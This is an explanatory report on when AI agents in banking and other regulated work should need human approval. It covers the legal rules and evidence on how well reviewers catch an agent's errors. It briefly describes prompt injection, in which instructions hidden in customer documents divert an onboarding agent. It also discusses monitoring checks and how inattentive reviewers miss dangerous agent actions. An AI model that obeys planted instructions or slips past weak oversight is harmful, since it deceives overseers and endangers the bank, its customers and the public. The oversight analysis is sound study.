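# Human approval or delegation: AI agents in multi-step regulated work

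## What is the choice between human approval and delegation?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions through tools, such as searching a register, updating a record or sending a letter. A chatbot produces text that has no further effect until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent can take the action itself. Banks, hospitals and insurers now use agents for work with many steps, and each must decide which steps need a person's approval and which the agent may complete alone. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, says a bank should first establish the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors, and who can intervene.

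Definitions of "agent" differ. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says that most include some independent planning and action over several steps towards a user's goal. Later steps rely on earlier ones, so an early error can affect the rest of the work. In IMDA's example, one agent makes up an inventory figure, and the agents downstream order too much or too little stock. Because agents do some of their own planning, nobody can list in advance every action an agent might propose.

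A regulated domain is a field in which the law or a supervisory authority imposes duties on how an organisation makes, records and answers for its decisions. Errors have more serious consequences there. For example, a bank that opens an account for a company under sanctions may have broken the law even if no money moves. For some decisions, the law also requires a person to take part.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that the choice between human approval and delegation will remain as agents improve, because capability and autonomy are separate. By autonomy they mean how far the designers let an agent run without its user, so even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of the software that surrounds language models, also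 treat autonomy as a setting that an organisation can adjust for each task and each tool. Capability still matters, since nobody should delegate a step that the agent keeps getting wrong. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions, points out that most agents are not fully autonomous. Many are semi-autonomous, meaning that they complete some steps alone, within limits, and refer the rest to a person.

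### Gates and switches

With a human in the loop, an action takes effect only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can intervene. Under full delegation, or "out of the loop", the agent acts and nobody can stop that particular action.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think that the real difference between being "in the loop" and "on the loop" is causal, although the words "in" and "on" suggest distance. Their test amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if the process halts without their action, and on the loop if it goes ahead unless they intervene.

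The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" don't describe how carefully a person reviews decisions. A manager who signs every file unread is in the loop, because nothing takes effect without the signature. A supervisor who studies every decision but never objects is on the loop, because each decision would have taken effect anyway. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person who can intervene may protect the public better than a careless one who must approve each decision. That seems right, though it would take experiments to show how often real reviewers catch errors.

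Human oversight also varies by timing. A person can watch live and step in, read the logs each evening to change the next day's decisions, or set limits beforehand and revise them in light of results. Much of what organisations call full delegation is probably this last kind, in which someone has chosen which actions to allow but nobody sees the individual actions.

A single process can mix all of these. In Baum and Laux's example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, so the driver is a gate. It picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so there the driver is a switch. In an emergency, it brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, although a person may have adjusted the brake's sensitivity in advance. Whether this car has a human in the loop therefore depends on which of its actions is meant.

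### Where the phrase comes from

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces "human in the loop" to three fields, and the person had a different job in each.

In aviation, automation flies the aircraft, and the crew's job is to prevent harm when the automation does something it shouldn't.

In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human's job was to authorise the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, sorted robotic weapons into those that use force only on a human command (in the loop), those that a human can override (on the loop), and those that need no human input (out of the loop). A US Defense Department directive on such weapons, issued the same month, used different terms. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) matched "on the loop" to the directive's "human-supervised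 autonomous weapon system". The concern was partly about responsibility. Human Rights Watch argued that if a robot picks an unlawful target, it would be unsatisfactory to blame the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer. It also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was nominally on the loop but their actual supervision was too limited to matter.

In machine learning, the human's job was to supply training data. Baum and Laux describe active learning as the typical arrangement: a system repeatedly selects the examples for which its predictions are least certain, and an annotator labels them. The labels are used to train the model, so a customer or patient isn't necessarily waiting for them.

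An approval click at a bank can prevent harm, authorise a decision and produce training data, but these purposes call for different people and different cases. Preventing harm takes someone who can spot a rare bad file among many good ones. Authorising takes someone with the standing to answer for the decision, who may be poor at spotting errors. Training data should come from the uncertain cases, which aren't always the dangerous ones. An organisation that reports having "a human in the loop" hasn't explained which of these purposes the human serves. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent's user often has to oversee it while using it to do their own work.

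Engineers were grading the division of labour between people and machines well before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, introduced a scale of ten levels of automation. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors standard, describes the scale in plain words. At level 1 the system offers no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it acts if the user approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the user vetoes in time. From level 7 upwards it acts first and tells the user less and less, until at level 10 it acts with no human intervention.

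Levels 5 and 6 are adjacent on the ten-level scale of automation, but Baum and Laux point out that the person's role changes between them. At level 5 the system acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA's advice was stricter than either level, limiting automation to suggesting a preferred action.

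Later scales follow the same pattern. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from the undersea scale through the levels of driving automation to five levels proposed for agents by Feng and colleagues. Feng and colleagues name each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, or observer. The agent contacts an approver only in specified risky situations, and an observer can only monitor the agent.

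### Where the person can stand

In working systems the designer has to put the person at some definite point, and Zhou and colleagues find three common placements.

- **Approval before the action.** The agent pauses at an approval gate before anything potentially consequential and waits for a yes or no.
- **Review after the action.** The agent acts, and a person inspects the result before the agent commits it or carries on.
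- **Escalation.** The agent runs alone until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then stops and asks.

Approval beforehand delays harmless actions along with harmful ones. Review afterwards is useful only within the reversibility window, the time during which someone can still undo the action without too much expense or disruption. With escalation, a bad case reaches a person only if it sets off a trigger.

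Programmers, who have used agents heavily, seem to reserve approval for a minority of work. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) found human approval in 36% of the coding-agent specifications in a public collection, concentrated where actions were destructive, financial, external or on live systems. This finding describes coding practice and doesn't show that the same share would suit a bank.

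### A bank taking on business customers

A bank's agent might handle 400 new business customers in a ten-hour day, or one every 90 seconds. For each customer, the agent collects documents, identifies the company's owners, and screens their names against sanctions lists (people and firms with whom the law restricts dealings). It then sets a risk rating that determines how closely the bank will watch the account, asks the customer for any missing documents, and opens or refuses the account. If every customer goes through all six steps once, the agent completes 2,400 steps a day, or four a minute.

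The bank is invented, but Goldman Sachs worked with the AI company Anthropic to build agents for this kind of onboarding work, according to American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*. The agents review documents, decide whether to ask for another, and notice, for instance, that an owner's spouse also holds a share and needs a separate check. Marco Argenti of Goldman called these "micro decisions within boundaries".

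The six steps differ a lot in what an error does:

| Step | Can the bank undo it? | Who suffers from an error? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect documents | Yes. The agent can fetch a paper again. | The customer, mostly through lost time |
| 2. Identify owners | Yes, until the account opens. | The bank and the public, if a hidden owner gets through; anyone the agent wrongly names as an owner |
| 3. Screen names | Yes, until the bank acts on the result. | The bank and the public after a missed match; an innocent customer after a false one |
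| 4. Set a risk rating | Yes, but a rating that is too low means lighter monitoring until somebody corrects it. | Victims of financial crime if the rating is too low; the customer if it is too high |
| 5. Write for missing papers | No. The bank can only send a correction. | The customer, especially if the letter discloses private details to a stranger |
| 6. Open or refuse the account | In part. The bank can freeze an account, but money that has left may be gone. A refused business can reapply, after a delay. | The bank and victims of crime after a wrong opening; the customer after a wrong refusal |

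Step 5 is among the hardest of the six steps to undo, though it looks the most clerical. Steps 2 to 4 mostly change the bank's own records, and the bank can easily rerun them until step 6 acts on them. IMDA makes the same contrast between an agent that schedules meetings and one that emails people outside the organisation.

But an error at one step also affects later steps. Suppose the agent misses an owner at step 2. Step 3 then runs correctly on an incomplete set of names and finds nothing, so the officer who approves the account at step 6 sees a clean file. The officer can catch the mistake if they check the company register themselves, but not if they read only the agent's summary of it. In either case the officer is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but only checking the register gives them an independent view.

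For a single customer's file, the bank could let the agent collect documents alone (human out of the loop) and have someone watch the risk ratings on a dashboard (human on the loop). It could also have the agent escalate every possible sanctions match to a person and require a person's signature before the account opens (human in the loop).

### What approval and delegation each offer

Approval lets the bank have the agent's work checked by someone who may know things the agent doesn't. It also means that a named person made the decision, which matters to a supervisor, a court or a refused customer. Approval is also a defence against misuse. At step 1 the agent reads papers supplied by strangers, some of whom want a crooked company to get through. They may try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document to divert the agent from its task. If a person must approve the decision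 at step 6, the attacker has to fool that person too.

One argument for delegation is speed. Citigroup used AI to cut the document review for opening an account from 60 minutes to 15, as part of a wider push to automate 50 compliance-heavy processes, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Used AI to Shrink a 60-Minute Document Review to 15 Minutes* (2026). If those times held for the example bank, its 400 daily reviews would take 100 hours of work instead of 400. These figures don't show whether the faster reviews are more or less accurate. But slow reviews can also do harm, because an honest business without an account may be unable to pay its staff.

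Delegation could also increase volume and consistency, with the four-hundredth file of the day getting the same treatment as the first, though I'd be careful about assuming the consistency.

Zhou and colleagues note that language models often work out a long procedure afresh each time instead of repeating it exactly, so two similar files can get different treatment. When an agent is consistent, it also repeats its mistakes. A wrong instruction about ownership thresholds would affect all 400 customers a day, while one confused officer would affect a few dozen.

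Adding more approval steps won't necessarily give the bank more of the benefits of approval. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people who answer many requests in a row stop paying close attention to what they approve. Requiring approval for every step at the example bank would generate four requests a minute, all day.

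## When does the law require a person to decide?

For some decisions, an organisation can't choose freely between approval and delegation, because the law requires a person to take part. People use "human oversight" for at least four different legal duties:

1. A person must make the decision.
2. A person must be able to intervene while the system runs.
3. Someone affected by a decision may demand that a human review it afterwards.
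4. A named person or firm must answer for the result.

An organisation has to include an approval step only when the law requires a person to make the decision. If the law requires only that people be able to intervene, a stop button and someone competent to press it are often enough. If it grants a right to human review, the organisation needs staff who can reopen a case, but the agent's decision can take effect in the meantime. A manager who is accountable for the results can still let an agent act alone if they are willing to bear the consequences.

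### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, concern "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, policing and consumer credit. Others are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it.

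Article 14 is mainly about design. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the people overseeing a high-risk system to do five things:

- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
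- stop it safely

None of these abilities requires the system to wait for approval. A person with a good dashboard and a working stop button could have all five, so a human on the loop can satisfy Article 14. But oversight must also match the system's risks, autonomy and context. If an action has no reversibility window, the stop button may be used too late, and a gate may be the only adequate measure.

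Article 14 requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but it sets no limit on how many errors they may miss. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle a requirement for "effective" oversight. An inspector would need to run an experiment to find out whether reviewers catch mistakes, which is harder than testing a stop button.

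Article 14 does explicitly require human approval in one case, remote biometric identification, such as picking out a wanted person's face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The rule doesn't apply to a bank that compares a customer's face with their passport photo, because Annex III, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be.

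Deployers have their own duties under Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system helps make decisions about people, they must tell those people. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that financial law already imposes on them. Authority seems important, since a reviewer who needs a manager's consent to refuse a file probably lacks it.

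Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The law firm Cooley explains that the technical standards weren't ready, so companies would have had to demonstrate compliance without them. The Commission had wanted the transition period to start only once it confirmed that standards were available. Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

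Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that a company installs in early 2027 might therefore be exempt from Articles 14 and 26 for years. But developers often replace the language model inside an agent, and the company would have to work out whether that counts as a significant change.

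Adding an approval gate won't take a system out of the high-risk class. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement can't change. Human involvement can only help show that the system does narrow procedural or preparatory work, which may qualify for an exemption. One example in the Commission's *Essential Services* is a tool that flags suspicious benefit claims. The tool is high-risk even though a case handler takes over every flagged claim, because the flag determines who faces delay and further scrutiny.

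### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closer to requiring a human decision, and it already applies. It covers decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan. The article gives people a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, and the EU's data protection board reads this as a prohibition that applies even if the person doesn't object, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank.

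Article 22 requires a person to decide by default, with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person affected, a law authorises it, or the person affected has explicitly consented. In these cases, the firm can delegate the decision and offer human review afterwards. A legal analysis on Mondaq explains that the firm must still tell people about the automated processing and let them request human intervention, give their view and object.

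In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder for firms to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on the machine's output, which the word "solely" also seems to allow. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will pay what they owe. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

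The Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection if the score counted only as preparation, because SCHUFA would then owe the applicant no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank usually couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that having a reviewer who typically follows the score may no longer keep a decision outside Article 22.

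*SCHUFA* involved two separate companies. When an agent and its reviewer work for the same firm, the more direct question is whether the reviewer's involvement is meaningful. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber in 2023. Uber said its staff had reviewed decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts, but the court found that the company hadn't shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

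To find out whether a reviewer is checking an agent's recommendations, a firm could look at which documents the reviewer opened and whether they notice errors that the firm has planted. This would be better evidence than how often the reviewer disagrees with the agent, which can't settle the question. A reviewer who accepts 98% of the recommendations may be signing them unread, or may be checking an agent that is right 98% of the time.

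Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, separately from the AI amendments, to let firms use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that member states had agreed their position on the wider package of data protection changes. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that negotiations with Parliament come next. The current Article 22 applies until the Council and Parliament agree on a text.

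### The UK's different default

The UK kept Article 22 after Brexit, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces it with four new articles, 22A to 22D. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

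The main difference between EU and UK law is that the EU prohibits significant automated decisions unless an exception applies, while the UK generally permits them with safeguards. A UK firm must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK keeps the stricter approach mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information on health or ethnicity.

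A UK lender can therefore let an agent refuse ordinary loan applications and have staff review only the cases where people complain. This saves a lot of reviewing, but an applicant who doesn't realise the agent made a mistake may never ask for a human. British firms also can't always ignore the EU rules. Financier Worldwide's *Automated decisions under the GDPR and the AI Act* notes that the two regimes affect businesses that operate in, sell to or monitor individuals in the European Economic Area and the UK.

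### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can adopt a bad algorithm and present the human as the safeguard. Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they justify using it at all and produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. The public would also get a say.

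Article 22 is vulnerable to this argument. It prohibits only solely automated decisions, so a firm gains a legal advantage by adding a person, whether or not that person catches any errors. *SCHUFA* and the requirement of meaningful involvement limit this advantage but don't remove it. The AI Act is less vulnerable because adding a human reviewer doesn't make a high-risk system any less regulated. Article 14 also directs human oversight particularly at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied, so in principle the human isn't the only safeguard.

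One reply to Green is that accuracy isn't the only reason to want a human decision. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, connects the rule with human dignity and the idea that nobody should become the mere object of a machine's decision. That seems a good reason to let refused applicants put their case to someone who can change the outcome. It is a weaker reason for an approval gate, since an officer who signs hundreds of files a day may never hear from any of the applicants.

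In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish considers what happens to the reviewer, comparing the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. After an accident, the nearest human takes the blame, even if they had little control, and the technology keeps its reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly an aircraft that automation usually flew for them. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors.

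Accountability could strengthen approval gates by giving reviewers a reason to refuse files they haven't had time to read, but only if they can slow the queue without being punished. Article 26 helps somewhat, since it places legal duties on the deploying organisation and requires it to give overseers authority and support. Elish's argument also suggests holding the person who controls staffing and system design accountable, as Britain's rules for senior bank managers try to do, instead of whoever clicked "approve".

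### Which of the bank's six steps need a person?

If the example bank is in the EU and its agent checks only for money laundering, sanctions and similar risks, none of the six steps is high-risk under the AI Act. Annex III covers systems that judge the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, not companies). The European Commission's draft guidelines exclude from this category anti-money-laundering tools that don't assess creditworthiness, and systems that assess only companies.

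That could change if the bank extended the agent's job. Sole traders count as natural persons, so an agent that also used a sole trader's personal finances to decide on an overdraft would probably be high-risk. The draft guidelines treat an agent's linked actions as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. The bank couldn't then exempt the document collection as clerical unless it was separable and didn't materially influence individual cases.

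Article 22 also protects only natural persons, so it could help a sole trader whom the agent refuses, but not a company. The company's owner might still argue that the refusal significantly affects them too. For most of the bank's 400 daily customers, then, neither the AI Act nor the GDPR clearly requires an approval gate.

The requirement to involve a person comes from the law on financial crime. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation applies directly from 10 July 2027 (Nonnemann, *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*). Article 76(5) (official text, EUR-Lex) permits banks to use automated and AI-assisted decisions on certain conditions, including "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to accept or refuse a customer, or to increase or reduce the checks on them. The provision refers to customers in general, including companies.

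| Step | High-risk under the AI Act? | Anti-money-laundering regulation, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect documents | No | No approval required, but the bank must keep records |
| 2. Identify owners | No | No separate approval required |
| 3. Screen names | No | No approval of the screening itself; the compliance officer sends any report of suspicion to the authorities |
| 4. Set a risk rating | No, unless it also assesses a natural person's creditworthiness | Meaningful human intervention if the rating increases or reduces the checks |
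| 5. Write for missing papers | No | No approval required, but the letter must not reveal a money-laundering analysis |
| 6. Open or refuse the account | No, with the same exception as step 4 | Meaningful human intervention either way; the customer may obtain an explanation and challenge the decision |

The regulation therefore requires a person to decide at step 6 for every customer, and at step 4 whenever the rating changes the level of checks. If every rating changed the level of checks, the bank would need 800 approvals a day, compared with 2,400 if a person approved every step. If an officer decided the rating and the account together, there would be 400 files to review each day.

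The regulation makes the decision "subject to" intervention that ensures its accuracy and appropriateness. This reads more naturally as a requirement to involve the person before the account opens, though a bank might argue that intervention could come afterward. But a review the next morning would be little use if the money had already gone.

Customers have a right to challenge the decision in the same process, so the bank must be able to reopen a file. It must also keep its due diligence records for five years after the relationship ends or after a refusal. An agent could gather the evidence and draft a report of suspicion, but under the regulation the compliance officer, a named person, is responsible for sending it.

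At step 5, the law lets the bank decide whether a person must approve the letter, even though a letter is hard to take back. Article 73 of the regulation forbids the bank from telling a customer that it is carrying out, or may carry out, a money-laundering analysis. An agent could break this rule by explaining why it wants another document.

Even where the law requires a person to decide, a signature may not be enough. An officer who approves an account after reading only the agent's summary has had no real chance to ensure the decision was accurate.

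## Do human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

An officer who signs off new accounts protects the bank only if they would refuse a bad one. Psychologists measure this ability with signal detection theory, which deals with people who must pick out rare or faint signals from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to people who monitor AI systems.

### Review as signal detection

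A reviewer can let a bad action through or stop a good one, so describing their performance takes two numbers. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong or harmful actions that the reviewer stops, and the miss rate is 1 − H. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer stops. H means little without F, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate.

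Sensitivity, written d', combines the two:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance along the bell curve, in standard deviations. z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. An officer who stops 84% of bad files and 16% of good ones therefore has a d' of about 2. An officer who stops 16% of both has a d' of 0, meaning they can't tell bad files from good ones.

Sensitivity depends on the evidence a reviewer sees as well as on their skill. If the agent's summary omits an owner, an officer who reads only the summary has a d' of 0 for that error, however hard they concentrate. Being stricter would only stop more good files.

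Reviewers also differ in how much evidence of a problem they need before they stop something. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the design of an AI tool can shift this threshold. Two tools may therefore give the same overall accuracy but lead people to make different mistakes.

The best threshold depends on how rare errors are. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives a formula for it. A reviewer should stop an item if the evidence is at least β times likelier to come from a bad item than from a good one, where

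β = (share of good items ÷ share of bad items) × (stakes for a good item ÷ stakes for a bad item)

The "stakes" are the value of judging that kind of item correctly plus the cost of misjudging it.

Suppose that 8 of the example bank's 400 daily files are bad and that the officer has a d' of 2. If stopping a good file matters as much as missing a bad one, β is 392/8, or 49, and the officer should approve unless the signs of trouble are very strong. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, the formula gives these results:

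| How the officer weighs mistakes | Bad files stopped, of 8 | Good files stopped, of 392 |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds equally (β = 49) | 1.4 (17%) | 0.6 (0.2%) |
| A missed bad file is 49 times worse (β = 1) | 6.7 (84%) | 62 (16%) |

The officer is equally skilled in both rows. In the first row they let most of the bad files through, yet they make only about 7 mistakes a day, compared with about 63 in the second. So a low hit rate may be a sensible response to rare errors rather than a sign of laziness. As agents improve and errors become rarer, sensible reviewers will approve even more readily.

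The officer's stakes may also differ from the bank's. If refusing a customer brings an immediate complaint from the sales team, while a bad approval is discovered two years later, the officer has a personal reason to behave as in the first row.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve individual actions. In August 2026, the company began handing most of these decisions to a separate model that blocks risky actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared this model with human reviewers.

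Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) stopped the dangerous command. The automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

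This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Most of them apparently weren't reading the prompts closely to begin with. The decline may also partly reflect differences between people, since each session contained only one planted command. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

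The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. It missed 116 others, and the testers blocked only 6 of those (5%). If Anthropic had required both to approve each command, the total caught would have risen only from 937 to 943. An organisation that adds a human reviewer to an automated check can't assume that the reviewer will catch what the check misses.

It's hard to say whether 13.6% is too low or too high an estimate for a bank, because the test conditions were very different. The testers were coding in a test environment, not on their own projects, and had nothing of their own at stake. A bank officer who has to answer for a file may read it more carefully. But the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas criminals design a front company's papers to look normal.

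Anthropic also published no false-alarm rates for the experiment, so nobody can calculate d' for the testers or the check. Claude Code users reject about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. If the testers stopped harmless commands at that rate, their d' was about 0.8, which is poor but better than chance. The check's 89% would be less impressive if it also blocked a lot of harmless work. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, so the check probably wasn't blocking constantly. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result too, because it was making the check the default.

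Data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the check. The comparison wasn't randomised, and the two groups of sessions may have involved different work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

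### What approval rates show about attention

The planted command is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate in Claude Code. Users there approve 97% of requests for single actions, and Anthropic thinks this suggests that many approve by reflex, but nearly all of the requests may have been harmless.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They review the whole plan before the agent starts, when changing direction is easy, and they probably read plans more closely than single commands. But they may also reject a safe plan because they wanted something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes.

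Approving a good plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced developers, some of whom treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A reviewer who reads only the plan won't know if the agent departs from it.

Frequent permission prompts can also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses these prompts.

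Experienced users seem to oversee the agent differently from beginners. In data that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% with experience, according to The Decoder. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions, according to Anthropic's text as reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

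Anthropic interpreted this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and step in when necessary. That's plausible, but there are simpler explanations. Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some beginners may not have changed the settings yet. And people who have turned off the prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop an action, because they can no longer reject it at a prompt.

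The interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors people caught or missed. The agent also initiates some of the oversight. On complex tasks, Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The way programmers approve commands may not show how professionals behave when they must answer for a decision. Researchers have studied doctors more directly, in several cases by deliberately giving them wrong advice.

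One such trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Each of 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

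For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received error-free advice averaged 84.9%. So automation bias affected the doctors even though they had trained to resist it and had more than 12 minutes per case.

Experience reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

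Doctors can also put too much weight on citations. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone. The physicians then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. In the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times (65%). Physicians kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did.

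Those numbers are small, and some of the wrong answers may have been more convincing than others. Still, a bank officer could face the same temptation if the agent's summary links every owner's name to an entry in the company register. The links make the listed names easy to check, but they don't help the officer notice that an owner is missing.

Explanations don't reliably help reviewers catch an AI's mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even with visual explanations. People also defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

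### When people and AI do better together

Working with AI often improves doctors' results. In the dermatology study, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, the physicians corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

For an approval gate, though, the more relevant comparison is between the agent with a reviewer and the agent alone. The evidence that doctors improve on AI answers is weaker than the evidence that AI helps doctors. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study of 101 physicians in which AI help raised their scores. Physicians with AI help still scored below many AI systems working alone, partly because they left out valuable AI recommendations. Had they included them, the combined answers would have beaten both the physicians and the AI. A reviewer can therefore do harm by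 rejecting good advice as well as by accepting bad advice.

Some reviewers resist bad advice. Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, with an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, wrong AI answers with fluent explanations reduced laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu attributes this to experts' ability to check an explanation against what they already know, whereas other people may treat it as part of the evidence.

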